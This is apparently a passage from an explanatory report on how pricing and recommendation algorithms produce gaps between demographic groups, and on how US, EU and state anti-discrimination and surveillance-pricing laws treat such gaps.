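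Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167 percent of the time, against 0.131 percent), so the system does not seem to have learned to stop showing it to women because they were less interested. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not clearly related to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country, though it might have been if the system had learned local prejudices.

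Lambrecht and Tucker think other advertisers outbid the careers site for women's attention. When somebody opens a page, the platform holds an auction among advertisers, decided by how much each will pay for a click and how likely the person is to click. Suppose the careers site bids $0.20 for anyone, while a homeware shop bids $0.15 for men and $0.25 for women. If clicks on both adverts are equally likely, men see the careers advert and women see the shop's. The careers site wants an even audience and the shop wants customers, so neither is trying to keep women from seeing the careers advert.

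Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women on average, with the clearest differences for those aged 25 to 44. One possible reason is that women who clicked on a separate online retailer's adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers site paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, as one would expect if it lost the more expensive auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the auctions themselves and call their evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

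More men than women also saw similar adverts on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, 9,595 men and 1,560 women saw them. However, men there clicked more often, so predicted interest may have added to the effect of cost.

Cost doesn't explain every such gap. In a later experiment aimed at high schools, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) found in *STEM and teens* that girls received on average 24 fewer showings of an advert than boys, even though both groups cost the same to reach.

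In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the problem could affect adverts for anything, including insurance and shoes. It could also affect a shop's own pages when sellers bid for sponsored positions. If sellers of expensive kettles bid more to reach one group of Birch's customers, that group will see fewer cheap kettles near the top of the page, whatever its members prefer. Reading the code of Birch's ranking system would not reveal the problem, because the difference between groups would come from the bids.

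### Small groups and thin data

A system has less data to learn from when a group is small. Suppose 20 percent of a group would buy a lamp at $40. A shop that estimates this share from 10,000 past visitors will typically be wrong by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 4 points if it has only 100 past visitors.

The shop may also overlook what makes a small group different. The LASSO, which Dubé and Misra used at ZipRecruiter, may drop a feature that matters a lot for 1 percent of customers, because that feature barely improves the overall fit. Those customers may then get the price or the page that suits the majority.

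Larger errors don't necessarily mean higher prices. Kallus and Zhou show that the error in a price depends on both the error in predicted sales and the error in how fast sales are predicted to fall as the price rises. Suppose a shop has no costs and would really sell 100 − p lamps at a price of p dollars. Its most profitable price is then $50.

| Sales the shop predicts | Predicted sales at $50 | Price it charges |
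| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 − p (correct) | 50 | $50 |
| 110 − p | 60 | $55 |
| 160 − 2p | 60 | $40 |

Both wrong predictions overestimate sales at $50 by ten lamps, but one leads the shop to charge too much and the other too little. Random errors can help buyers on average. At $50, the shop's customers get a total surplus of $1,250. If errors make the price $40 half the time and $60 the other half, their average total surplus is $1,300, because more people buy when the price is low.

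Recommendations differ from prices because an error in either direction makes them less suitable, if the system is designed to show people what they want. Thin data may therefore be a bigger problem for small groups in recommendation than in pricing. However, Kallus and Zhou's argument is theoretical, and they did not measure such errors at a real shop.

### Why deleting the trait leaves the gap

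Deleting ethnicity from a shop's data often fails to prevent a gap between ethnic groups because other data act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of data, such as a postcode, that carries information about a trait the system is not given.

Suppose a shop with zero costs has 100 customers in group X and 100 in group Y. In group X, 80 customers live in the East and 20 in the West. In group Y, 20 live in the East and 80 in the West. The shop records each customer's group and district.

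First, suppose willingness to pay depends only on the district. Everyone in the East, which has no other shop, would pay $60, and everyone in the West would pay $30. The shop charges those prices. On average, group X is charged $54 and group Y $36, a gap of $18. Deleting group membership from the shop's data changes nothing, because the shop wasn't using it.

Now suppose willingness to pay depends only on the group. Everyone in X would pay $60 and everyone in Y would pay $30, wherever they live. With both features, the shop charges each group what it would pay, and the gap is $30. If the shop stops using the group, it earns the most by charging $60 in the East, where most people are in X, and $30 in the West. The gap shrinks to $18, but the 20 people from Y who live in the East are now charged $60 and don't buy.

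| Willingness to pay depends on | Gap with both features | Gap with district only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| District | $18 | $18 |
| Group | $30 | $18 |

Once the shop has deleted the group from its data, its prices are the same whether the district matters in itself or only stands in for the group, so the prices can't reveal which is true. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test that puts the deleted trait back into the statistical model and checks whether the estimated effect of the other feature, here the district, changes. If only the district matters, living in the East adds $30 to willingness to pay whether or not the model includes the group. If only the group matters, living in the East seems to add $18 when the model omits the group and nothing when the model includes it. The test requires the trait data that the shop has deleted.

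Deleting the district as well may not be enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature, such as a name on a CV, can reveal somebody's gender, and so can a combination of features, such as a browsing history. A proxy may also work for only part of a group. A surname, for example, might identify the children of immigrants, but not those who changed their name on marriage. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that some measures of a proxy's strength can miss these partial associations.

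For the same reason, Strack and Yang argue that banning the explicit use of protected characteristics may have little effect on personalised prices. The invented users in the experiment with AI shopping assistants were an exception, because nothing else in their profiles could act as a proxy for wealth.

### When deletion makes things worse

Sometimes a system needs the trait to interpret its other data. Suppose a shop records how long customers spend on a lamp's web page. Of 900 sighted customers, 90 spend more than ten minutes and would pay $60, while the other 810 decide quickly and would pay $30. Ten blind customers would also pay $30, but they all spend more than ten minutes because they use screen readers, software that reads the page aloud, and the page is slow to listen to.

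A shop that doesn't know which customers are blind will charge $60 for a lamp after a long visit, because 90 sales at $60 bring in more than 100 sales at $30. All ten blind customers then face a price of $60 and none of them buys, while sighted customers face $33 on average. If the shop knew who was blind, it would charge those ten customers $30, which is $3 below the sighted average rather than $27 above it.

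A ban on using the trait can also make a gap harder to repair. Suppose the shop with two districts now faces straight-line demand with the same slope in each, and its most profitable prices are $60 in the East and $30 in the West. A new rule says that X and Y must face the same average price. If the shop can't see the group, it has to charge the same price in both districts, and $45 loses it the least profit. If it can see the group, it could take $9 off every price for X and add $9 for Y. In the West, people in X would then pay $21 and people in Y $39, both less than $45. Kallus and Zhou find more generally that some customers in both groups can do better when a seller under such a rule is allowed to use the trait.

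Other customers would be worse off. In the East, people in group X would pay $51 and people in group Y would pay $69. Charging two neighbours different prices because of their group is disparate treatment.

Lambrecht and Tucker encountered this conflict in practice. The simplest way to show the careers advert to equal numbers of men and women was to run a separate campaign for each sex, each with its own budget. Facebook rejected the single-sex adverts because it did not let employment adverts exclude either sex, a policy meant to comply with US law against employment discrimination. The policy stopped advertisers from deliberately excluding women, but it also blocked this attempt to reach more of them.

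### Cost, taste and timing

When the Wall Street Journal confronted Staples and other companies in 2012, they said their prices and offers differed because the cost of doing business varied from place to place, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. Timing can also produce a gap. If people in one district work late shifts and travel when few drivers are available, they will pay more for rides than people who travel at noon, even if both groups would be charged the same fare at the same time.

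Taste matters most for recommendations. If one group of Birch's customers drinks more green tea, its members may be glad to see more temperature-controlled kettles. But ranking products by profit margin could produce the same difference between groups.

These explanations concern why a gap arises, and some do not lessen the burden on the people affected. A late-shift worker who pays more for every ride home, for example, is still worse off than someone who travels at noon.

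Much of the evidence also describes areas rather than individual people. Suppose fares average $3 a mile in a district that is 70 percent non-white and $2 a mile in a district that is 30 percent non-white, with equal numbers of rides in each. If the riders resemble the residents, non-white riders pay $2.70 a mile on average and white riders $2.30. But the district averages would be the same if all the riders in the first district were white and all those in the second non-white, and then white riders would pay $3 and non-white riders $2. Pandey and Caliskan had no data on individual riders and say that nobody can assume a rider's background from the neighbourhood.

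The problem is smaller for The Princeton Review because everyone who entered the same ZIP code got the same price. Census data are therefore enough to show which residents would have faced higher prices, though not which of them looked for a tutor or paid for one. Area data are least informative about personalised pages, because two neighbours can see different products at the same time.

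## What anti-discrimination law says about unintended differences

Suppose again that the lamp shop charges $60 in group A's postcodes and $30 in group B's. Each group has five people, and each person stands for a thousand similar customers. Four of the people in A and one in B belong to an ethnic minority. On average, the shop charges minority customers $54 and everyone else $36. Whether that is lawful depends largely on whether the relevant law covers disparate impact or only disparate treatment.

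A shop owner who charges people more because of their ethnicity commits disparate treatment, even if the owner only wants to raise profits. The same is true of an owner who picks postcodes to make the minority pay more.

An owner who learns about the gap and keeps her prices anyway is in a safer position. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, and legislators knew the law would put women at a disadvantage. The Court held that discriminatory intent means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts often apply the same distinction to companies.

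Disparate impact liability doesn't require an intent to discriminate. The idea comes from Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), an employment case. Duke Power reserved the better jobs at a North Carolina plant for people who had a high-school diploma or had passed two general tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The company couldn't show that either requirement selected better workers, and the Supreme Court ruled against it without finding that it had intended to exclude anyone.

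### The three-step test at the lamp shop

American courts usually handle a disparate impact claim in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice burdens a protected group more than others. The business can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would also serve that purpose.

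The effect at the lamp shop is the $18 price gap. Proving such a gap with real customers would take statistics, but here the shop's price list is enough.

Justifying the price difference is harder. If couriers charged more to reach group A, the shop could point to its costs. But its prices differ only because people in A will pay more, so its purpose is profit. In a 1994 joint policy statement on lending, US agencies accepted that both cost and profitability could be relevant to a justification. Yet if extra profit always sufficed, no business that gains from a practice would ever fail the test. In Griggs, the company could have checked whether people with diplomas did the job better, but there is no comparable standard for a price that simply earns more.

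The result may then turn on what counts as an alternative. The shop could choose among these prices.

| Price in A and in B | Average price for the minority | Average price for others | Gap | Profit per ten customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 and $30 | $54 | $36 | $18 | $360 |
| $40 and $30 | $38 | $32 | $6 | $320 |
| $40 and $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 | $280 |

Charging $40 in A and $30 in B removes two-thirds of the gap and costs the shop $40 in profit. If an alternative must serve the shop's purpose equally well, and that purpose is profit, no alternative qualifies, because the shop has already chosen its most profitable prices. If the alternative only has to serve the purpose reasonably well, the shop could lose the case.

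### How little federal law reaches an ordinary shop

No general US federal statute forbids unintended racial price gaps in shops. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, the federal law aimed most directly at price discrimination, is an antitrust law that Congress passed to help independent shops whose suppliers gave better prices to big chains. A wholesaler may break it by selling the same lamp to one shop for $18 and to a competing shop for $25, if the difference may harm competition. The Act doesn't protect a shopper who pays more than another for the same lamp, because people buying lamps for their own homes don't compete with each other.

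Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, comes closer. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have, and since 1991 it has expressly covered a contract's terms, which include the price. But it reaches only intentional discrimination, and a plaintiff must show that the loss would not have happened but for race. The Supreme Court unanimously settled that second requirement in Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media (2020), in which a company owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen had sued Comcast for refusing to carry its television channels. A lower court had let the case proceed on the basis that race need only have played some role in the refusal.

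The lamp shop's postcode model would probably pass that test. Somebody in group A would still pay $60 for the lamp if they had a different ethnicity and the same address. A customer could win by proving that the owner chose postcodes in order to charge the minority more, but would need evidence of the owner's reasons as well as her prices.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in places of public accommodation, which it defines mainly as hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. Ordinary shops aren't covered, though a department store can be if it has a café. Title II also doesn't prohibit sex discrimination. Even where it applies, as it does to a hotel that personalises its room rates, the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact.

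Disability is an exception, because the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids shops to use criteria that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. A shop that charged blind customers $60 because their screen readers made their visits longer would therefore face more legal risk than one that priced by postcode. However, federal courts disagree about whether this part of the Act covers online-only shops.

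### Credit and the end of the effects test

Credit was the main exception for gaps by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate. Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The next year the Federal Reserve added an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act.

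*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the old official commentary. Under that commentary, a lender's practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a way that had less unequal effects.

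In 2013, the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had taken over Regulation B in 2011, applied this to prices. Ally Financial let car dealers add a markup of their choice to a loan's interest rate. The agencies alleged that Black borrowers had paid about 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers because of these markups, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. The agencies didn't have to show that any dealer meant to overcharge Black customers. This is one of the closest US cases to the lamp shop's, since the dealers set prices person by person and the gap appeared only in the averages.

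The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective 21 July, removes the effects test from Regulation B, which now says that the Act doesn't provide for such a test. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or another protected trait.

The CFPB bases its main argument on how the credit law's wording differs from the Fair Housing Act's. The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to refuse or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. A landlord can make homes unavailable to a group without meaning to, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase when it allowed disparate impact claims about housing in the Inclusive Communities case of 2015. The credit law only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race and the other listed traits, which the CFPB takes to concern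 the lender's reasons. The CFPB also objects that the Federal Reserve drew the effects test solely from congressional committee reports, without examining the law's text.

Critics answer that Congress chose those words soon after Griggs, in which the Court used the phrase "on the basis of". A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and cited Griggs as a guide. The Act also lists intent as one factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Supporters of the change note that only one federal appeals court has squarely held that the Act covers disparate impact, while others have assumed it.

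The CFPB's position is hardest to reconcile with another section of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans. That section doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation and relied on an older case about aid to schools, in which a neighbouring phrase in the statute did refer to effects. The credit law has no such phrase. The distinction is real, but it means that only one of two similarly worded bans on lending discrimination would cover disparate impact.

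The agency also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when they design their policies, or will avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict. The first worry has some merit, since the shop with two districts could equalise its two groups' average prices at less cost if it could see which group each customer belonged to. Critics objected that the agency gave no examples of lenders behaving this way, and argued that deliberate discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decisions. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed the change, but the agency adopted it as proposed.

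Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The Alliance argues that neither the statute nor the case law had changed. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the agency. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

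Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. However, federal agencies are unlikely to bring many such cases. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the FTC has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under federal anti-discrimination law. The housing department has also proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, although NCLC notes that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still stand.

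### New Jersey applies the test to shops

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and apply the three-step test to places of public accommodation, which include retail shops under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Online shops probably count too, because New Jersey's highest court held in 1999 that a "place" need not be a fixed location.

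A customer of the lamp shop would first need empirical evidence. In the rules' example about hiring, knowing some women whom an employer rejected and some men whom it hired isn't enough, but the rates at which it selected women and men could be. By the same reasoning, two neighbours who compared screenshots of a lamp's price would need more systematic evidence. The shop would then have to show, also with evidence, that its prices were necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". If it did, the customer would have to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. In housing cases, the business would instead have to show that there was no such alternative.

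The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights's draft rules required an alternative to be "equally effective", but the Division dropped those words after the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and the state bar association objected. Business groups complained that companies would have to accept alternatives that served their purposes less well. The Division answered that an alternative must still serve the business's purpose, but may take somewhat more work, time or money than the original practice.

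The lamp shop would earn $320 by charging $40 and $30, which is $40 less than it makes now but $40 more than it would make with its best single price. If a court accepted profit as the purpose of these prices, it might well find that they serve that purpose. But the parts of the rules on public accommodations cover religious dress, schools, police and prisons, and include no example about retail prices, so a customer who sued over the price of a lamp would be asking the court to decide a new question.

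A business can sometimes find a better alternative by changing what its system predicts. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General and Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) describes software that helped the US tax authority choose whom to audit. When the software predicted how likely people were to have misreported their taxes, it disproportionately picked Black people and people with lower incomes. When its designers had it predict the amount of unpaid tax instead, it picked more high earners and more people who weren't Black. The guidance also cites research on software that sets sales commissions on car loans. The researchers found that a company could change the software to prevent gender discrimination and still increase its profits.

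Most small shops would rent a pricing model rather than build one. New Jersey's rules require a business that relies on an outside vendor's system to take reasonable steps to ensure the system complies with the law. The draft rules gave the example of an employer that used a technology company's hiring algorithm. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights deleted the example from the final version but kept the duty, and did not define which steps are reasonable. Under the earlier guidance, a business may be liable even for a tool it did not develop.

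The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Division had already rejected a similar argument from the US Chamber of Commerce, replying that the rules create no defence for intentional discrimination.

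### California mostly requires intent

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers all business establishments, including shops, and is strict about open discrimination. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court ruled for a man who had asked car washes and nightclubs for the discounts they gave to women. Setting prices by sex violated the Act even though the businesses bore men no ill will.

In 2018 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to age. The dating app Tinder charged people aged 30 or over $19.99 a month for a premium subscription and younger people $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder said market testing had shown that younger users had less money to spend. The court didn't accept this common reason for group pricing as a justification for charging customers differently by age, and let the lawsuit go ahead.

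In Harris v. Capital Growth Investors (1991), two women challenged a landlord who accepted only tenants with an income of at least three times the rent, a rule they said excluded women more often than men. The California Supreme Court held that the state's Unruh Act requires intentional discrimination and doesn't protect people from unequal treatment based on their income. The intent requirement has an exception for disability, because a violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act automatically violates the Unruh Act, with or without intent.

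A price gap that brings a company to court when it openly uses age may be lawful when a model produces it indirectly. If Tinder had set its prices using phone models and musical tastes instead, and older people had still paid just as much extra, they would probably have had no claim without evidence that the company chose those features in order to charge them more.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

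EU law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. A directive from 2000 forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services to the public, including in shops, and another from 2004 does the same for sex. Under both, a neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin or one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

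The leading case, CHEZ (2015), is also about a neighbourhood. CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, normally mounted customers' meters 1.7 metres up, but it put them at six or seven metres in a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, saying that people there had tampered with meters. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained that she couldn't read hers. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could bring a claim, since the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. It accepted preventing theft and protecting safety as legitimate aims, but told the Bulgarian court to check whether the company could have achieved them by less harmful means, and whether the harm to the residents was disproportionate to the benefit.

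The lamp shop would have to answer the same questions, and the one person in A who isn't from the minority could raise them too. The shop would again have difficulty justifying its aim. In a 1986 case about pensions at a German department store, the Court allowed a business to justify unequal effects by a "real need" of the company. Covering higher delivery costs would easily qualify, but it is much less clear that charging more to people with few other shops nearby would.

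In an article on price discrimination, Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that online price differences can amount to indirect discrimination, but finds large gaps in the protection. People may never learn that somebody else saw a lower price. The law also doesn't cover many differences that people would consider unfair, because they follow traits it doesn't protect. For pricing, the most important of these traits is income. If Staples had charged poorer areas more in Europe, the directives would have helped only where those areas also differed from others in ethnicity or sex. EU law on goods and services doesn't cover age or religion either, though some member states protect more traits than the directives require.

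### Whether these laws reach steering

Birch charges everyone the same price for each kettle, so a law that covers only price differences for the same product would not apply. The Robinson-Patman Act, for instance, concerns goods "of like grade and quality", and a plain kettle and a temperature-controlled one are different goods. Section 1981 could in principle apply to a shop that deliberately steered people by race, but federal courts have usually required shoppers to show that the shop prevented a purchase or tried to. Birch has not prevented Daniel from buying the plain kettle, since he can still scroll down and buy it for $20.

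In American law, steering is best known from housing. Estate agents who show Black buyers homes only in Black neighbourhoods violate the Fair Housing Act, even if each home has the same price for everyone. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General and Division on Civil Rights note that automated tools can now determine where people are shown homes, and so could steer buyers in the same way.

In credit, Regulation B used to forbid practices that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait, which could cover how a lender aimed its adverts. The 2026 rule limits the ban to statements. Cooley explains that a lender's choice of where to advertise no longer counts by itself as discouragement, nor does encouraging one audience count as discouraging everyone else. NCLC predicts that lenders will show their best products to selected audiences and steer protected groups towards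 subprime loans. Doing this deliberately because of race would still be disparate treatment, but a system that learned the pattern by itself would be much harder to challenge.

New Jersey's rules apply to any "practice or policy" of a shop, which is broad enough to include the order of products on a page. Suppose Ruth and Daniel represent two ethnic groups. Given the predictions and costs from the first Birch example, the shop can rank its kettles in three ways.

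| Birch ranks by | Ruth sees first | Daniel sees first | Expected margin from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $20 kettle | $50 kettle | $1.70 |
| Chance of purchase | $20 kettle | $20 kettle | $1.00 |
| Margin | $50 kettle | $50 kettle | $1.80 |

Daniel's group would first have to show that seeing the $50 kettle is a burden on its members rather than a good guess about what they like. It could then propose either of the other rankings as a less discriminatory alternative. Ranking by margin would also meet the stricter standard that New Jersey rejected, because Birch would earn more from it. But it would remove the difference by showing Ruth the expensive kettle first too, which wouldn't help Daniel. Because disparate impact law compares groups, a shop can comply with it even if its page suits none of its customers.

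In California, the legality of an unintended difference depends on whether the system uses the protected trait. In 2023 an appeals court let a woman sue Facebook under the Unruh Act over insurance adverts that she said she hadn't seen because of her age and sex. She alleged that Facebook's own system used both traits to decide who saw an advert, and the court treated this as intentional discrimination. The gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advert probably arose because other advertisers paid more to reach women. A gap like that would be harder to challenge under the Act if the platform itself ignored sex.

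EU law may apply most broadly. The complaint in CHEZ was about electricity meters placed too high for people to read and the suspicion this cast on a whole district, not about the price of electricity. A group that has to search harder for cheap products might therefore have a claim even if everyone is charged the same prices. For sex discrimination, however, the 2004 directive excludes the content of advertising, and it isn't clear whether that exclusion covers the choice of who sees a sponsored product.

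A Dutch case shows that an equality body will examine a recommendation algorithm on these grounds, though the case concerned jobs, which fall under separate EU rules. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm had discriminated by sex when showing job adverts to Dutch users. The institute's decisions are not binding.

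## Laws on the use of personal data in pricing

Other laws require a seller to tell customers when it has used their personal data to set a price, or forbid that use altogether. Enforcing these laws does not require proof that one group paid more than another.

These laws are mostly new. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills in 2026 alone that sought to regulate some form of data-driven pricing.

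### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* reproduces its text. A business that uses an algorithm and a New York consumer's personal data to set a price must display these words with the price:

"THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA"

Personal data here means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, which is broad enough to cover some random price tests. If a shop picks each visitor's price at random but saves a cookie so that the visitor keeps seeing the same price, its algorithm arguably uses data linked to a device, even though the price doesn't depend on anything about the visitor.

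The act exempts insurers, many financial companies and discounts for existing subscribers. It also exempts ride-hailing fares that use a passenger's location only to calculate the trip's length and duration. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. She must first send the business a letter that gives it time to comply. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. She has asked New Yorkers to report companies that do not show the notice, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

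Retailers had already challenged the act under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. They argued that the notice forced them to criticise their own pricing, which they considered good for consumers. A federal judge dismissed the case and, according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*, called the notice "plainly factual". MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* explains that a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

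The sentence is also not very informative, because Alder would show it both to Ruth beside her $30 kettle and to Daniel beside his $36 one. Daniel would not learn that he was paying more than other people, and Ruth might leave a shop that was offering her its lower price.

### Three bans

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey went further in 2026 and banned some prices based on personal data.

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
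| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and delivery services | Retailers and delivery services | Anyone selling groceries, except restaurants |
| Products | Food exempt from sales tax | Consumer goods and services | Food, and paper, cleaning, beauty and pet products |
| Forbidden | Higher prices | Customised prices, with wide exceptions for discounts | Any price variation, with narrower exceptions |
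| Who can enforce it | Attorney General, after 45 days' notice | Attorney General | Attorney General and customers |
| Starts | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), a Maryland food shop may not use personal data to set a higher price for untaxed food. The law calls this "dynamic pricing", although the term here means a price personalised for one consumer. It exempts loyalty schemes, temporary discounts and prices that people get by agreeing to share their data. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat violation.

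The law sets no baseline for deciding whether a price is "higher." If a supermarket charges one customer $12 for a bag of coffee and everyone else $10, it appears to violate the law. But if it marks the coffee at $12 and sends everyone else a temporary $2 coupon, the exemption for discounts probably applies, even though no one's final price has changed.

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026), a price counts as discounted only if it is verifiably lower than the one the shop has regularly advertised to the public for a reasonably substantial time. This makes it harder for a shop to invent a price in order to mark it down, but the shop can still choose a high regular price. The lamp shop could advertise its lamps at $60 and send everyone in group B a $30 coupon to win or keep their business, which would result in the same prices as group pricing.

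Shops in Connecticut must publish the terms of loyalty schemes and of discounts for broad groups, such as students. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this requirement as covering every exempt discount, but the law's text doesn't clearly apply it to discounts meant to attract or keep a customer. In its statement on the signing of Connecticut's surveillance pricing bill, Consumer Reports asks legislators to require disclosure as a condition of the exemptions, so that businesses can't secretly profile people and offer them different prices.

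Connecticut also requires businesses outside the ban, such as hotels, to show a notice if they use personal data to raise a price online. The notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", so Daniel would learn more from it than from New York's version. A business doesn't have to show the notice if the price is its regularly advertised one.

The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) covers price reductions as well as increases, because its definition of a price includes targeted discounts. A grocer may still offer discounts on publicly disclosed terms to a broad group, such as teachers or veterans. It may also use a loyalty scheme to send individual coupons based on past purchases, if customers choose to join and all members get benefits under uniform terms. It may not use the data behind these discounts for anything else without consent.

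New Jersey is the only one of the three states that lets customers sue, and they can claim triple damages. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear how a court would calculate a customer's loss. If lamps were groceries, a customer in group A who paid $60 might put the loss at $30, compared with the $30 charged to group B, or at $20, compared with the $40 that everyone would have paid under the best single price.

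The states also differ on location. Maryland lets shops charge different prices because supply or demand differs between places, which might well allow a grocer to copy Staples and give discounts to people who live near a rival. New Jersey has no such exception, and a committee there removed wording that would have excluded data used to assess "local marketplace conditions" from the act's definition of location. A chain in either state can still charge more in one store than in another, since this requires no personal data. The bans would therefore not remove any gap between groups that comes from store-by-store pricing.

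### Maryland's clause on protected class data

Maryland's law restricts the use of "protected class data", which is information that identifies a legally protected characteristic, directly or by implication, alone or combined with other information. A covered food shop or delivery service may not use such data to offer, advertise or sell something to the person the data describe if this has the effect of denying that person an advantage that others receive. The restriction applies to everything the business sells to consumers, including products outside the price ban.

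The clause resembles New Jersey's separate disparate impact rules because the state doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive. But the clause applies only if the shop used data that identify the trait. It would probably cover a system that combined surnames, addresses and purchases to estimate each customer's ethnicity. It is debatable whether the lamp shop's postcodes identify anyone's ethnicity "by implication", even though four out of five people in group A belong to an ethnic minority.

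In other ways the clause is stricter than an ordinary disparate impact rule. It protects individual customers, so a case need not rest on group averages, and it has no business necessity defence. In the text of the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act*, the exceptions for promotions and loyalty schemes seem to apply only to the price ban. But the official summary presents them as exceptions to the whole bill, so a shop accused of withholding coupons from an ethnic group might try to rely on them.

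### Pending bans, a missed deadline and a veto

New York may soon replace its notice requirement with a ban. The state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the act would forbid businesses from using personal data to set individual prices, but would allow loyalty schemes, coupons and discounts for groups such as veterans. The maximum penalty would rise to $5,000 for a first violation. For later violations, it would be $20,000 or the profit from the violation, whichever is greater. Companies whose algorithms change prices without using personal data would have to disclose how often prices may change and what affects them.

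On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a bill to ban surveillance pricing, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). The bill covers websites and physical shops, exempts genuine discounts and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not yet signed the bill as of 17 November. Seattle's mayor signed a similar ban in October.

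California nearly banned personalised pricing by retailers. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session. The Assembly had already passed an earlier version but did not vote on the Senate's changes by the midnight deadline, so the bill failed.

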